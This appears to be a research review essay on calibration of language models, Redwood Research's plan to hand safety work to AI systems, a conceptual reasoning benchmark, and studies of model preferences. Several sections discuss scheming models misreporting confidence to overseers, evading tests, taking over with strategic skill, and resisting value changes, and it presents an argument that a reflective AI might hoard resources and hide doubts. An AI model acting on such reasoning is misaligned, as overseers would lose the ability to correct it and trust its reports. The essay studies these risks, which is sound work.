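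Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, show that correcting a predictor's confidence by topic can still leave it miscalibrated for some answers within a topic. They looked at computer-security questions where a predictor, already corrected by topic, gave Qwen3-8B's answer a 70% to 80% chance of being correct. These predictions averaged 76.1%, close to the 74.7% of answers that were correct. But when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, it was right only 50.0% of the time, compared with 90.6% for the rest. The example covers fewer than a hundred answers, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

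Their method corrects such errors in four steps:

1. Start with a rough estimate of the probability that each answer is right.
2. Group the answers by topic and by features of the reasoning, such as whether it expresses uncertainty or revises an earlier claim. Another language model does the labelling for the reasoning groups.
3. Using answers already marked right or wrong, find the combination of group and confidence level where the estimates do the most damage.
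4. Replace the estimate there with the actual share of right answers, and repeat until the remaining errors are small.

On the data used to fit it, each correction lowers the Brier score by the share of answers it affects times the square of the change in their estimate. If a tenth of answers have an estimate of 0.76 but half of them are right, correcting the estimate to 0.5 lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.26², or about 0.007. On new questions from four benchmarks, adding the reasoning groups to the topic groups lowered the Brier score by between 4.5% and 15.0%.

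This method doesn't change the model, whereas RLCR trains the model to state better-calibrated confidence. The corrected estimates go to whoever runs the predictor. That is attractive if the model might be misaligned, because overseers get better information about the model's answers without improving the credences the model itself uses. Fedorova and colleagues also point out that they never use the estimates as a reward, so the procedure gives the model no incentive to disguise its reasoning.

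### Calibrated but uninformative

A model that states its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer is calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The RLCR model did only slightly better than this on HotpotQA. Its accuracy was 62.1%, and stating that figure every time would have given a Brier score of 0.235, compared with its actual score of 0.21. A more direct measure is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. This is 0.5 for a model that always states the same number and was 0.69 for the RLCR model. The model is therefore worse at recognising which of its answers are wrong than its low calibration error of 0.03 might suggest.

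When Damani and colleagues rewarded calibration without rewarding correct answers, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. It was perfectly calibrated and had a Brier score of 0, the best possible, but it never answered a question correctly. A model can also be calibrated overall by always stating its average accuracy as its confidence. Multicalibration makes this harder because it requires calibration within each group of questions, and a constant confidence fails when the groups differ in accuracy.

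### Questions nobody can check

RLCR and Fedorova and colleagues' predictor both require training questions whose answers can be checked, so neither can learn directly from a question like whether an argument for an AI system's safety is sound.

There is some evidence that calibration learned on checkable questions carries over to new subjects. RLCR improved a model's calibration on subjects it hadn't been trained on. Fedorova and colleagues also found that corrections based on features of the reasoning transferred fairly well between benchmarks, perhaps because hesitating between two answers suggests an error in any subject. But the RLCR model's calibration error was seven times as large on the unfamiliar datasets as on HotpotQA, and those datasets still had questions with short, definite answers. The error could be much larger for philosophical or strategic arguments, and researchers would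 have no answer key to measure it against.

If a judge's verdict replaces the answer key, the model learns to state the probability that the judge will approve, because Damani and colleagues' proof holds for any yes-or-no signal. Suppose the judge accepts a certain kind of unsound argument 80% of the time. The model gets the most reward by stating 0.8, even if its own credence that the argument is sound is 0.1. Training would then reward the model for misreporting its credence, and its calibration against the judge's verdicts would look excellent.

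### Stated confidence and action

Sun and colleagues, who compared models' reported credences with their choices, distinguish decisions that go wrong because the credence is bad from those that go wrong because the model doesn't act on its credence. Suppose a model must decide whether to issue a hail warning. A needless warning carries a loss of 3 and a missed storm a loss of 7, so a warning is worthwhile if the chance of severe hail is above 30%. If the true chance is 40%, the average loss is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from warning and 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 from staying silent. The table splits the avoidable loss between the two kinds of error.

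| Stated credence | Action | Cost of the bad credence | Cost of not acting on it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | warns | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.40 | stays silent | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.20 | stays silent | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.20 | warns | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |

In the last row the model makes the right decision, but anyone who relied on its stated credence would have predicted the opposite.

Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on tables of past cases, hail forecasts and clinical notes. Rewarding accurate credences improved decisions in all three tasks when the model stated its credence and then chose an action in the same conversation. When the researchers asked for the two separately, decisions improved much less than credences did. Rewarding the model for acting on its stated credence also helped less when the credence was no longer in the conversation. Mixing separate credence and decision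 exercises improved both, whether the researchers asked for them together or separately. Calibration training therefore doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence will predict its behaviour, so developers who want this have to train and test for it.

Some mismatches probably come from bad arithmetic rather than from the model acting on some other credence. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.5 chose the action that fitted a probability only 87% to 90% of the time, even when the researchers gave it the probability. The credences in these experiments were also about outside events rather than the model's own answers, and the model had no reason to mislead anyone.

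### Honest reports

A scheming model has a reason to mislead people. It could have a well-calibrated credence of 0.05 that a piece of code is safe but tell its overseers 0.95. RLCR scores only the confidence the model states, so it can't directly detect that this differs from the model's credence.

On questions with known answers, misreporting confidence reduces a model's expected reward. A model with an accurate credence of 0.6 that states 0.9 loses 0.09 on average. But a schemer could be honest on those questions and lie on the few that matter to it and that nobody can check. Even if every lie could be checked, lying in one answer out of a thousand would change its calibration error by at most 0.002, which is far too little to notice. Comparing what it says with what it does might expose some lies, but a careful schemer would make its visible actions fit what it had said.

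It therefore matters whether calibration training improves a model's credences or only its reports. Damani and colleagues' results are weak evidence that it mostly improves the reports. A second model, given the answers of the model rewarded only for being right, could estimate their reliability with a calibration error of 0.07, not far from RLCR's 0.03. So much of the information was already present in the questions and answers, and RLCR may mostly train a model to report it. If so, the training helps overseers more than it helps a scheming model, which could already use that information. The evidence is weak because the first model doesn't necessarily use the information that a second model can extract.

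An overseer needs a model to report its credences honestly more than she needs those credences to be calibrated. If an honest model reports 90% confidence and such answers turn out right 70% of the time, she can learn to read its 90% as 70%. A calibrated credence that the model misstates is useless to her, and it may help the model predict which lies she would catch. But she can correct an honest model's overconfidence only if she has a record of similar answers that someone has checked. Without one, she needs the credences to be calibrated as well as honestly reported.

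## Conceptual reasoning for AI systems that take over safety work

Safety strategy has almost no record of checked answers. An overseer who can't tell whether a plan for containing a new AI system is sound has to rely on the judgement of whoever wrote it. If AI companies hand this work to AI systems, those systems will need good judgement on the questions where training gives them the least feedback. This is the main argument for deliberately improving reasoning qualities, and it comes from Greenblatt and Stastny of Redwood Research.

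### Why a company might stop checking

In the handover Redwood Research describes, AI systems would do nearly all the work of building their successors, choosing a strategy, and dealing with outside threats such as a rival's misaligned system. Companies that refuse to hand over this work would fall behind. Once systems are capable enough, humans couldn't control a hostile one even if they kept checking its work.

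Suppose a company is three months ahead of a reckless rival, and the conceptual work it needs to finish before building anything more powerful would take its researchers 25 years. To finish within that lead, AI systems would have to work 100 times as fast as those researchers. If checking the work took humans a tenth as long as doing it, checking alone would take two and a half years. Messy conceptual projects probably take even longer to check, because a reader has to absorb most of the context before she can spot a mistake.

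Redwood Research would hand over safety work to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires, because stronger systems are more likely to scheme and harder to oversee. Stronger systems would be faster, but systems no cleverer than the best human experts might already run more than 30 times as fast as people. Humans would also need at least a few months to prepare the handover, and after that delay it matters little whether the systems work 20 or 500 times as fast as people.

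The systems would only have to be good enough to make their successors wiser and better aligned than themselves, and those successors could do the same. Redwood Research calls this a "Basin of Good Deference" and admits that nobody knows how easy it is to get into. If the systems get a good start, Redwood estimates a chance of over 90% that they would manage the risks with about a month's lead, though it puts a question mark after the number.

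Redwood Research raises a reason this "slightly above the minimum" plan could fail. Safety strategy offers few examples to learn from, so a system might need to learn from limited data as efficiently as a top human expert. Because AI systems train on far more data than any human sees in a lifetime, one that learned that efficiently would probably become superhuman at most things very quickly. In that case, no system would be both wise enough to trust with the work and weak enough to be fairly safe. Redwood Research guesses that learning this efficiently isn't necessary, but isn't confident.

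### What good judgement would consist of

Redwood Research wants the systems to match or beat the best humans on epistemic properties that nearly everyone agrees are good:

- skill at forecasting
- calibration across many fields
- open-mindedness
- updating by the right amount on evidence of many kinds
- freedom from motivated reasoning, which means arguing towards the conclusion one wants, and from other biases known to be harmful

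Developers have an advantage over teachers of humans because they can train a model on as many belief-updating problems as they like and measure the result. They can also find out what a given style of reasoning would have predicted about past events, which is hard to do for people because few have made enough predictions.

The systems' conceptual reasoning needs to be roughly as good as that of thoughtful people already working in AI safety. Redwood Research names four people whose epistemics would probably do: Rohin Shah, Jared Kaplan, Daniel Kokotajlo and Nate Soares. These four disagree enormously about AI risk, so a critic could say that at least some of them must be reasoning badly. Redwood replies that bad choices within this range might make the work several times slower without ruining it, that a developer could combine several styles of reasoning to spread the risk, and that human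 researchers doing the same work would disagree just as much. This is a good answer to someone who would rather leave the work to human researchers, but it is less reassuring to someone who would rather not build the systems at all.

An open-minded system, one that takes every argument seriously, is easier for a misaligned AI to manipulate. Redwood Research thinks the solution is for the system to allow for the possibility that evidence comes from an adversary. In Bayesian terms, if a manipulator could produce an equally persuasive argument whether or not the claim were true, the argument's likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the system should barely change its confidence in the claim.

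The plan has to assume that someone else has already dealt with scheming, because it relies on watching how systems behave in tests. A schemer could forecast well, give calibrated answers and weigh arguments fairly until its overseers stopped checking. Redwood Research estimates that if companies carry on as they are, slightly more of the danger comes from ordinary shortfalls in wisdom, competence or alignment than from schemers. For a careful company with months to spare, it expects most of the remaining danger to come from schemers. So careless companies may have the most to gain from wiser systems, but they are also the least likely to listen to them.

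Even with an honest system, someone has to find out whether its judgement is good on questions nobody can mark. The post suggests several ways:

- Never train the system on forecasting, then give it large resources and ask for the best forecasts it can make. A good result would suggest that it applies its abilities to unfamiliar work.
- Ask it to reproduce or improve on conceptual research that a few organisations have done but never published.
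- Remove a field's findings from the training data and see whether the system makes sensible progress from scratch.
- Train several copies with better and worse supervision. If behaviour on hard questions gets much worse as supervision weakens, it will probably fail on questions that no human can supervise.

### Skills that ordinary training leaves out or damages

In *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)*, a MATS page for people applying to be his research fellows, Caspar Oesterheld explains how his team at Redwood Research chose to work on conceptual reasoning. He expects AI systems to do most important work soon, including alignment research and advising on how to organise society. Many of the skills this work requires, such as coding and "some kinds of forecasting", also make AI dangerous, and companies already train them. He therefore looks for skills that would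 be good for the future and that default training won't improve much, or will make worse.

This target is narrower than Redwood Research's list of epistemic properties. The list includes forecasting, but Oesterheld counts some forecasting among the skills that need no help. The two positions are compatible if the list describes everything the systems must have and Oesterheld is choosing which parts outsiders should work on.

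His example of damage is sycophancy. A model that learns to please users will tend to find their arguments convincing, which is a serious handicap in philosophy. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, adds that safety training could make models reluctant to question widely accepted ideas. Redwood Research warns that a system with good judgement might conclude that the company that made it has been reckless, and an honest one would tell the staff. The company would then have a reason to train the judgement or the honesty out of it.

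### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

Conceptual reasoning by definition has no answer key to train or test against, so Cooper and colleagues grade arguments instead. People have argued for centuries about utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most total wellbeing, but both sides can often agree that a particular objection is good. For example, utilitarianism runs into trouble when the amounts of wellbeing are infinite. That objection is hard to dispute, but it isn't central, and it is nearly irrelevant against someone who has limited her claim to finite cases.

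Their dataset consists of short texts that defend a position, and critiques of those texts. Human raters give each critique seven scores from 0 to 1:

- Centrality: how important the point under attack is to the position.
- Strength: how well the attack succeeds.
- Correctness: how much of what the critique claims is true.
- Clarity: how unambiguous it is after careful reading.
- Dead weight: how much of it is beside the point.
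- Single issue: whether it sticks to one problem.
- Overall quality.

One of the positions claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. It argues that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline because Aunt Dahlia believes he morally ought to and all of her beliefs are true. One critique objects that the premise about her belief already contains an "ought". This is wrong because the premise reports only what she believes. Three raters gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, but Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave it 0.9 and called it excellent. A better critique, which scored between 0.95 and 1, points out that the premise that all her beliefs are true is implicitly a moral claim, since it implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do.

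The raters' scores are closer to each other than to the models' scores. Cooper and colleagues measure disagreement as a weighted average of the gaps between two sets of scores, giving half the weight to the overall score. On 209 critiques that both Cooper and Oesterheld had rated, Oesterheld's scores differed from Cooper's first scores by 0.139 on average. The figure for GPT-5, the best model at the time, was 0.208.

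In a separate test, four people rated all 52 critiques and two others rated some of them. They then spent seven or eight hours discussing their disagreements, with instructions not to give way merely because others disagreed. Their ratings differed from the final average by 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and by 0.058 to 0.069 after it, while GPT-5's ratings differed by 0.169. The comparison slightly favours the humans, since each person's own rating is part of the average. After the discussion, they strongly disagreed on only three critiques. Most of the large disagreements had come from reading a text differently, and the raters could often agree that a critique was strong even when they disagreed about whether its conclusion was right.

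The method has two serious weaknesses. First, Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the 2025 version and supplied about 65% of all the ratings, so a model's score mostly measures how closely it agrees with her. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that a rater with other intuitions might have scored some critiques very differently. Second, a model can infer a critique's quality from its writing style. Long critiques by the researchers are almost always strong, while critiques by language models are disproportionately weak. A model could therefore score well by recognising who wrote a critique, and training on the dataset might teach it to do that instead of to reason.

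### Extended reasoning barely helps

If skill at mathematics and coding carried over to philosophy, models that reason at length before answering should be much better judges of arguments. Cooper and colleagues tested this by comparing versions of the same model. They checked whether the model ranked the better of two critiques of the same position higher. The penalty for a mistake was the gap between the two human ratings, so ranking a critique rated 0.2 above one rated 0.9 gave a penalty of 0.7. A tie received half the penalty of a mistake. Random ratings gave an average penalty of 0.173, and GPT-5 had the lowest average, at 0.080.

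| Model | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 | 0.112 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.112 | 0.118 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.146 | 0.135 |

These numbers are each uncertain by about 0.02, so none of the differences means much. Cooper and colleagues guess that companies train extended reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, and that the skill doesn't transfer well to arguments. They still think longer reasoning could help. When they put worked examples in the prompt, models reasoned more thoroughly and avoided some of their mistakes.

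This supports Oesterheld's view that default training misses something. But the same study found that newer and larger models were usually better judges, and their ranking roughly matched other benchmarks. Companies' general improvements to their models were improving this skill too.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

In August 2026, Cooper and colleagues combined an enlarged version of the dataset with two other benchmarks to make the Conceptual Reasoning Index. Its scores run from 0, for random guessing, to 100. Four of the six authors work at Redwood Research and two at Anthropic.

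| Benchmark | What the model does | Items that count | Weight | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Rates arguments against a position | 1,461 arguments | 60% | 85 |
| ACCoRD | States probabilities and preferences that ought to fit together | 567 constraints | 20% | 100 |
| DTBench | Answers multiple-choice questions about decision theory | 407 questions | 20% | about 100 |

The enlarged dataset is called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA). Its arguments attack 560 positions in subjects such as philosophy, decision theory and risks from advanced AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes the score as the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the average of the experts' overall ratings, multiplied by 100. The correlation isn't affected by whether a model is consistently generous or harsh. That is an improvement on squared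 error, by which only a few leading models in 2025 did better than giving every critique the average score. The ceiling is 85 because human ratings contain noise that even an ideal judge wouldn't reproduce.

ACCoRD, the Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains, tests whether a model's answers are consistent on questions without known answers. Some of its constraints concern probabilities, such as the rule for conjunctions. Others concern preferences, where a model that ranks A above B, B above C and C above A would contradict itself. Language models wrote nearly 14,000 constraints of 18 types, and an automatic process filtered them. The researchers then checked and approved 567, about 4%, and only these count towards the index. If evenly spread, they would number about 31 per type, too few to say much about a model's performance on any one type.

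Cooper and colleagues think a very inconsistent model is poor at conceptual reasoning. But consistency is easy to train, so a developer could raise scores on a fifth of the index without improving the model's judgement.

DTBench covers problems in which an agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents will do, or about what someone has predicted. The best known is Newcomb's problem, in which you can take either a closed box or both that box and a second one containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Philosophers still disagree about which choice is right. Such problems are less far-fetched for AI systems, which may have to deal with exact copies of themselves. Epoch AI explains that the 407 scored questions have objectively correct answers, while another 130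 ask about matters of opinion, such as what to do in Newcomb's problem, and don't affect the score. Guessing gets 40% of the scored questions right.

The weights and ceilings give an estimated maximum index score of 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. On 10 August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 ± 2.1. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024. These latest published figures leave out every model released since. Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of DTBench questions correctly, so almost all future gains will have to come from judging arguments and from consistency.

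The index doesn't yet measure how well models produce arguments. Cooper and colleagues have a method for measuring this. One model writes a new argument against a position, and another rates it after seeing the human ratings of three existing arguments. They report that these ratings are fairly accurate and hope to add the test to the index later. AI systems that take over safety work would need to produce good arguments as well as recognise them, and a model could be much better at one than the other.

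### What the rise implies about neglect

Scores on the index rose steadily for almost two years, which seems to count against the claim that companies neglect conceptual reasoning. For most of that time, nobody was training models to do well on the index, because it didn't exist yet. Cooper and colleagues expect models to start reaching the ceiling on LMCA around August 2027.

The claim that matters for handover, however, is that conceptual reasoning improves more slowly than the abilities that make AI dangerous. A rise in one score can't test this without another score for comparison. Epoch AI reports that the leading score on its own index of general capability has also risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year since September 2024. The two indices use different scales, so their slopes can't show which ability is improving faster. Their similar shapes suggest only that conceptual reasoning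 has kept rising along with general capability.

Researchers could test the comparative claim with models of equal general capability released at different times. Suppose a cheap model from 2026 matches a leading model from 2025 on Epoch AI's index. If the newer model scores lower on the Conceptual Reasoning Index, companies are reaching the same general capability with less conceptual skill, and the neglect of conceptual reasoning is growing. If it scores higher, the market is correcting the problem.

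There are some signs that conceptual skill varies between equally capable models, but it would take a larger comparison to establish this. Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash were their companies' best models on many other benchmarks, but in each case another model from the same company did better on the Conceptual Reasoning Index. However, Fable 5 refused some of the questions, and Opus 5 answered those in its place. In the 2025 study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from October 2024, judged arguments slightly better than the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the gap was within the margin of error.

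Even if companies would reach a given level of conceptual reasoning by themselves, outside help could be useful by getting them there sooner. Redwood Research wants to bring forward the date when AI systems can do all safety work, relative to the dates when they become more dangerous. If outside help produced that level of reasoning six months early, then at the recent pace a company could get it from a model about 7 points lower on Epoch AI's index. That is more than the gap between OpenAI's o1 and o3, which were four months apart. The benefit depends on the company using the weaker model, as the substitution argument requires, and would disappear if the outside work took longer than the companies' own.

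### Does better judgement speed up AI research too?

Some people in AI safety think that outsiders shouldn't improve conceptual reasoning at all, because poor judgement on questions without clear answers makes AI systems bad at AI research in general, not just alignment research. Someone trying to build a more powerful model has to decide which of many ideas to test, interpret confusing results and drop a favourite theory when it fails.

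If so, the improvement would leave everyone less time before dangerous systems arrive. Suppose it brings AI systems that can do safety work forward by six months and dangerous systems forward by two. The safety systems gain four months relative to the dangerous ones, which is what Redwood Research is aiming for. But people who are negotiating a treaty, building tools to verify who is training what, or campaigning for a pause lose two months and get nothing in return unless the AI systems help them. Someone should therefore accept the trade if they expect safety to come mainly from AI systems, and oppose it if they expect it to come mainly from a treaty.

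One reply is that AI research depends less on this kind of judgement, because researchers can usually run an experiment and see whether the model improved. The results on extended reasoning offer some support, since training models in mathematics and code seems to have done little to improve their ability to judge arguments, so the skills may be fairly separate. But training models to judge arguments could improve their technical skills more than the reverse. Telling models to think step by step once looked like a harmless trick for getting better answers, but it worked in many subjects and helped lead to today's reasoning models. Researchers could test for such transfer by training a model on rated arguments and checking whether it also gets better at choosing machine-learning experiments.

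People who favour the work sometimes argue that outsiders are unlikely to affect AI progress at companies that spend billions on it. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that conceptual reasoning is neglected and easy to improve. If outsiders can make large gains because companies have overlooked the skill, and the skill is useful for AI research, then outsiders can speed up AI research. Supporters therefore have to argue that the skill overlaps little with what AI research needs. Redwood Research accepts that some general acceleration might be unavoidable. It also shares LMCA only on request, which gives it some influence over who trains on the data, but not over who copies a training method once it is known.

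### Skill or trust

Other critics agree that conceptual skill is useful, but think a lack of trustworthiness is what holds up handover. Current models flatter users, mislead them and sometimes ignore their developers' guidelines. Even a model that did excellent alignment research would be no use if nobody could trust it to report what it found. These critics expect conceptual skill to improve as models do, but think trustworthiness may not, so they would work on alignment directly.

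Handover has to wait until models are both skilled enough and trustworthy enough. If they become skilled enough in 2028 and trustworthy enough in 2030, gaining the skill a year earlier doesn't bring handover forward, and it means three years of more dangerous models instead of two. If they become trustworthy enough in 2028 and skilled enough in 2030, gaining the skill a year earlier brings handover forward by a year. The straight-line rise in the Conceptual Reasoning Index suggests that models will become skilled enough, which strengthens the critics' case, although running a research programme takes much more skill than judging short arguments well.

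Besides skill, Redwood Research wants the systems to be honest, to accept correction and shutdown, and to keep trying on tasks where nobody would notice if they slacked. It expects companies to solve a good part of this for commercial reasons, since customers want models that follow instructions. But customers won't pay for the work of ruling out scheming, or of getting models to try hard on questions that can't be graded. When a model gives a shallow answer to a philosophical question, for example, it may be unable to do better or it may not be trying. Overseers can't tell which until they know that models are capable of good conceptual work.

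Before AI systems take over safety work, companies will probably trust them with a few hard-to-check tasks while humans keep control of the rest. Better conceptual reasoning would also help AI systems with these early tasks.

### Strategy in an unaligned system

Wei Dai proposes making AI systems better strategists. He hopes that systems of roughly human ability would recognise that they aren't good enough at alignment, philosophy or strategy to build their own successors safely, and would help people arrange a pause.

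His warning that misaligned systems could use the same skill to take over turns the decision into a bet on how likely such systems are to be aligned. Call that probability p. If better strategy does an amount of good B in an aligned system and an amount of harm H in a misaligned one, the bet is worthwhile when

p × B > (1 − p) × H

If the harm H is five times the good B, p has to be above 5/6, or about 83%. It seems right to treat H as larger than B, because a takeover can't be undone, while people who miss one chance for a pause may get another.

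Developers can improve the odds by choosing when to train strategic skill. They could train it only after checking for misalignment, with tests that a scheming model couldn't pass. They could also train it early, while models still write out most of their reasoning and can't do much without doing so. If a weak model then began to plot with its new skill, people might notice while they could still stop it. But the knowledge of how to train the skill would remain, and a later developer could use it on a stronger model whose reasoning nobody can read.

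### Whether a good philosopher can be fully aligned

Dai's other argument is more surprising, because it implies that philosophical skill and alignment may pull against each other even in a system that nobody trained badly. It goes as follows:

1. A good alignment researcher has to understand what values are.
2. Philosophers haven't settled this, so a competent reasoner should be uncertain about it.
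3. On some of the views she should take seriously, doing what humans want isn't always right. If there are objective moral truths, for example, humans may be wrong about them, and an AI should perhaps follow the truths instead.
4. A competent AI should therefore have some doubt about whether to serve humans. It might prefer to gather resources and keep its options open until it has worked out what is right.
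5. Alignment training penalises such doubts, so it will tend to suppress or distort the reasoning that leads to them.

The distortion could take several forms. The model might become certain that there are no objective moral truths, because that view is the easiest to combine with obedience. It might be properly uncertain about ethics in general but never apply that uncertainty to its own values. Or it might keep its doubts and learn to hide them, which would amount to scheming. Dai sees a similar conflict with accepting correction, since a system wiser than its overseers will sometimes know that their corrections are mistaken.

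Dai's argument is a particular problem for Redwood Research, which wants systems that would still endorse their core preferences after understanding their situation well and reflecting on it at length. If Dai is right, the better a system is at reflecting, the less sure developers can be that it will meet this standard.

The weakest step in the argument is the one from moral doubt to gathering resources. Someone who is unsure about ethics can have good reasons to defer to others, including that her own judgement might be faulty. An AI whose values came from an imperfect training process has more reason than most to think so. The AI also doesn't have to control the options itself to keep them open. Under Redwood Research's plan, AI systems would preserve options for humans and leave the big moral decisions to them. An AI could regard that as the most sensible response to moral uncertainty,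 but only if it believed that humans would eventually choose at least as well as it would.

Developers might also avoid the conflict by dividing the work. One system could do philosophical research without having any goals of its own that the findings could cast doubt on, while other systems use those findings on behalf of particular people or institutions. It is unclear whether this separation would last, because a system that plans using philosophical findings has to understand them and could apply them to itself.

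The argument does suggest a use for consistency checks. If a model gives a 30% chance that objective moral truths exist, and a 50% chance that an AI ought to put them before its developers' wishes if they do, it should give at least a 15% chance that an AI ought to do so. If it says 1% when asked about itself, and gives no relevant difference between itself and other AIs, training has probably distorted its reasoning. A developer who removed this inconsistency by training the model to lower the first two numbers would make it consistent but worse at understanding philosophy.

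### Models that haven't noticed their own goals

Some misaligned models might be harmless only because they are muddled. Such a model has tendencies that add up to goals its developers wouldn't want, but it doesn't look far enough ahead, or think carefully enough about itself, to notice this. Better conceptual reasoning would allow it to notice, and it could then start to scheme. If most misaligned models are like this, developers should want their models to have as little conceptual reasoning as possible for any given level of other abilities, which is the opposite of Redwood Research's advice.

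The substitution argument is a weaker reply here than usual. If a model's inclination to scheme depends directly on its conceptual reasoning, a smaller model trained to the same conceptual level as a larger one will be just as inclined to scheme, though less good at it. The smaller model is still an improvement for a company that will hand over safety work to AI anyway, since that company needs the conceptual reasoning in either case. But if a company could manage without handing over the work, a model with weaker conceptual reasoning is safer.

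Muddled reasoning is also unlikely to stop a model from discovering that its goals conflict with its developers' once AI systems have taken over safety work. Redwood Research expects these systems to do the equivalent of decades of human work and to keep learning about themselves and their situation as they go. A model that could discover such a conflict would therefore have plenty of time to do so, with nobody checking. If a model is going to discover the conflict, it is better that this happens in a laboratory while humans are still reading its work.

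## Whether more coherent models are safer or more dangerous

If some misaligned models are harmless only because they are muddled, making a model more coherent could make it more dangerous. Several studies seem to bear on this, but researchers use the word "coherent" for three different things:

- Credences are coherent when they obey the probability axioms (probabilistic consistency).
- Preferences are coherent when a single ranking of outcomes can describe them. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea has no such ranking.
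- Behaviour is coherent when a model does much the same thing each time it faces the same task.

A system can have one kind of coherence without another. A forecaster could have perfectly consistent credences about rain without caring whether it rains, and a chess program that always plays the same losing opening behaves very coherently.

Imran and colleagues explain why people worry about agents with both coherent credences and coherent preferences. Such an agent behaves much like an expected utility maximiser, which picks the action with the best outcomes on average, weighted by its credences. If its preferences conflict with people's, it has reasons to resist shutdown and to deceive. Consistent credences alone don't give a model goals, but they make it better at achieving the goals it has. Better inference from evidence also helps a model recognise when it is being tested. Imran and colleagues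 see benefits too, since people can more easily predict a coherent model and explain complicated goals to it.

### Coherent preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models have coherent preferences. Their method has four steps:

1. Write 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, global poverty falling by 10%, or an asteroid devastating the Earth.
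2. Show a model two outcomes and ask which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. Ask again with the order swapped, and record how often the model picks each outcome.
3. Give every outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², chosen to fit the recorded choices as well as possible.
4. Check how often these utilities correctly predict the model's choices.

The fit assumes that the model picks outcome x over outcome y with probability

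Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If the average utilities differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, for example, the model should pick the better outcome 84% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models and found that the larger ones were more decisive and that a single set of utilities predicted their choices better. The larger models also had fewer preference cycles, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of options formed a cycle.

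One of their tests also involves credences. The value a model puts on a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 should equal the average value of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by how likely each is to win. The gap between the two was smaller in more capable models, and its correlation with scores on the exam benchmark MMLU was −67.6%. This is only weak evidence about credences, because if a model values all the candidates about equally, almost any credences will give the right average.

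Some of the preferences were objectionable. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They also implied that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans. A model may deny such preferences when asked directly. Larger models were more opposed to having their values changed. More reassuringly, they were also more opposed to gaining power by physical force.

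The exchange rates between lives sound more precise than they are. Mazeika and colleagues fit the utility of N lives in a country with the curve a × ln(N) + b. If two countries have the same a, the number of lives in one that the model treats as equal to a single life in the other is

exp(difference in b / a)

Suppose the difference in b is 1.15. If a is 0.5, the exchange rate is about 10 to 1, and if a is 0.25, it is about 100 to 1. When a is small, the model's choices barely respond to the number of lives, so a model that only slightly favours one country would seem to value lives extremely unequally. That is still a defect, but it may be closer to insensitivity to numbers than to a settled view that Americans matter less.

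Critics of the method have pointed out that in several cases the order of the options affected a model's answer more than their content did. Averaging over both orders partly corrects for this. A model that always answers "A" picks each outcome half the time, so it is scored as indifferent, which seems reasonable because people who don't care may also pick the first option. Position alone therefore can't produce a ranking. But the order effect suggests that many of the preferences are weak, and weak preferences may not affect what a model does outside a two-option survey. When Mazeika and colleagues let models answer freely, for example by naming one painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time.

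*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) supports both the finding and the doubt. It repeats the procedure with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of choices left out of the fitting. But its subtitle describes "a utility-behavior gap", and if models often act without regard to these preferences, coherent survey answers are a poor guide to what they will pursue. The link with model size also looks weaker here, since a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters scored 93.6%, about the same as the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2.

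*Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses the same kind of question in a more demanding test. It groups outcomes into ladders of seven related statements and compares each statement with 30 others, repeating each comparison 20 times. A model might rank the statements within a ladder perfectly but be erratic when comparing them with something else. Predicting choices between unrelated outcomes could miss this inconsistency.

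The finding that larger models resist changes to their values also warrants some caution. Mazeika and colleagues describe futures in which one of the model's preferences has reversed, then correlate the strength of that preference with how highly the model rates the future. A strongly negative correlation means the model tends to give lower ratings to futures that reverse its stronger preferences. But noise pushes any correlation towards zero. Suppose the true correlation is −0.6 in every model. If only 25% of the variation in each set of a small model's scores is real, the measured correlation will be about −0.15. If 90% is real in a large model, it will be about −0.54. The large model would appear much less willing to accept correction, even though the only difference was that it answered more reliably.

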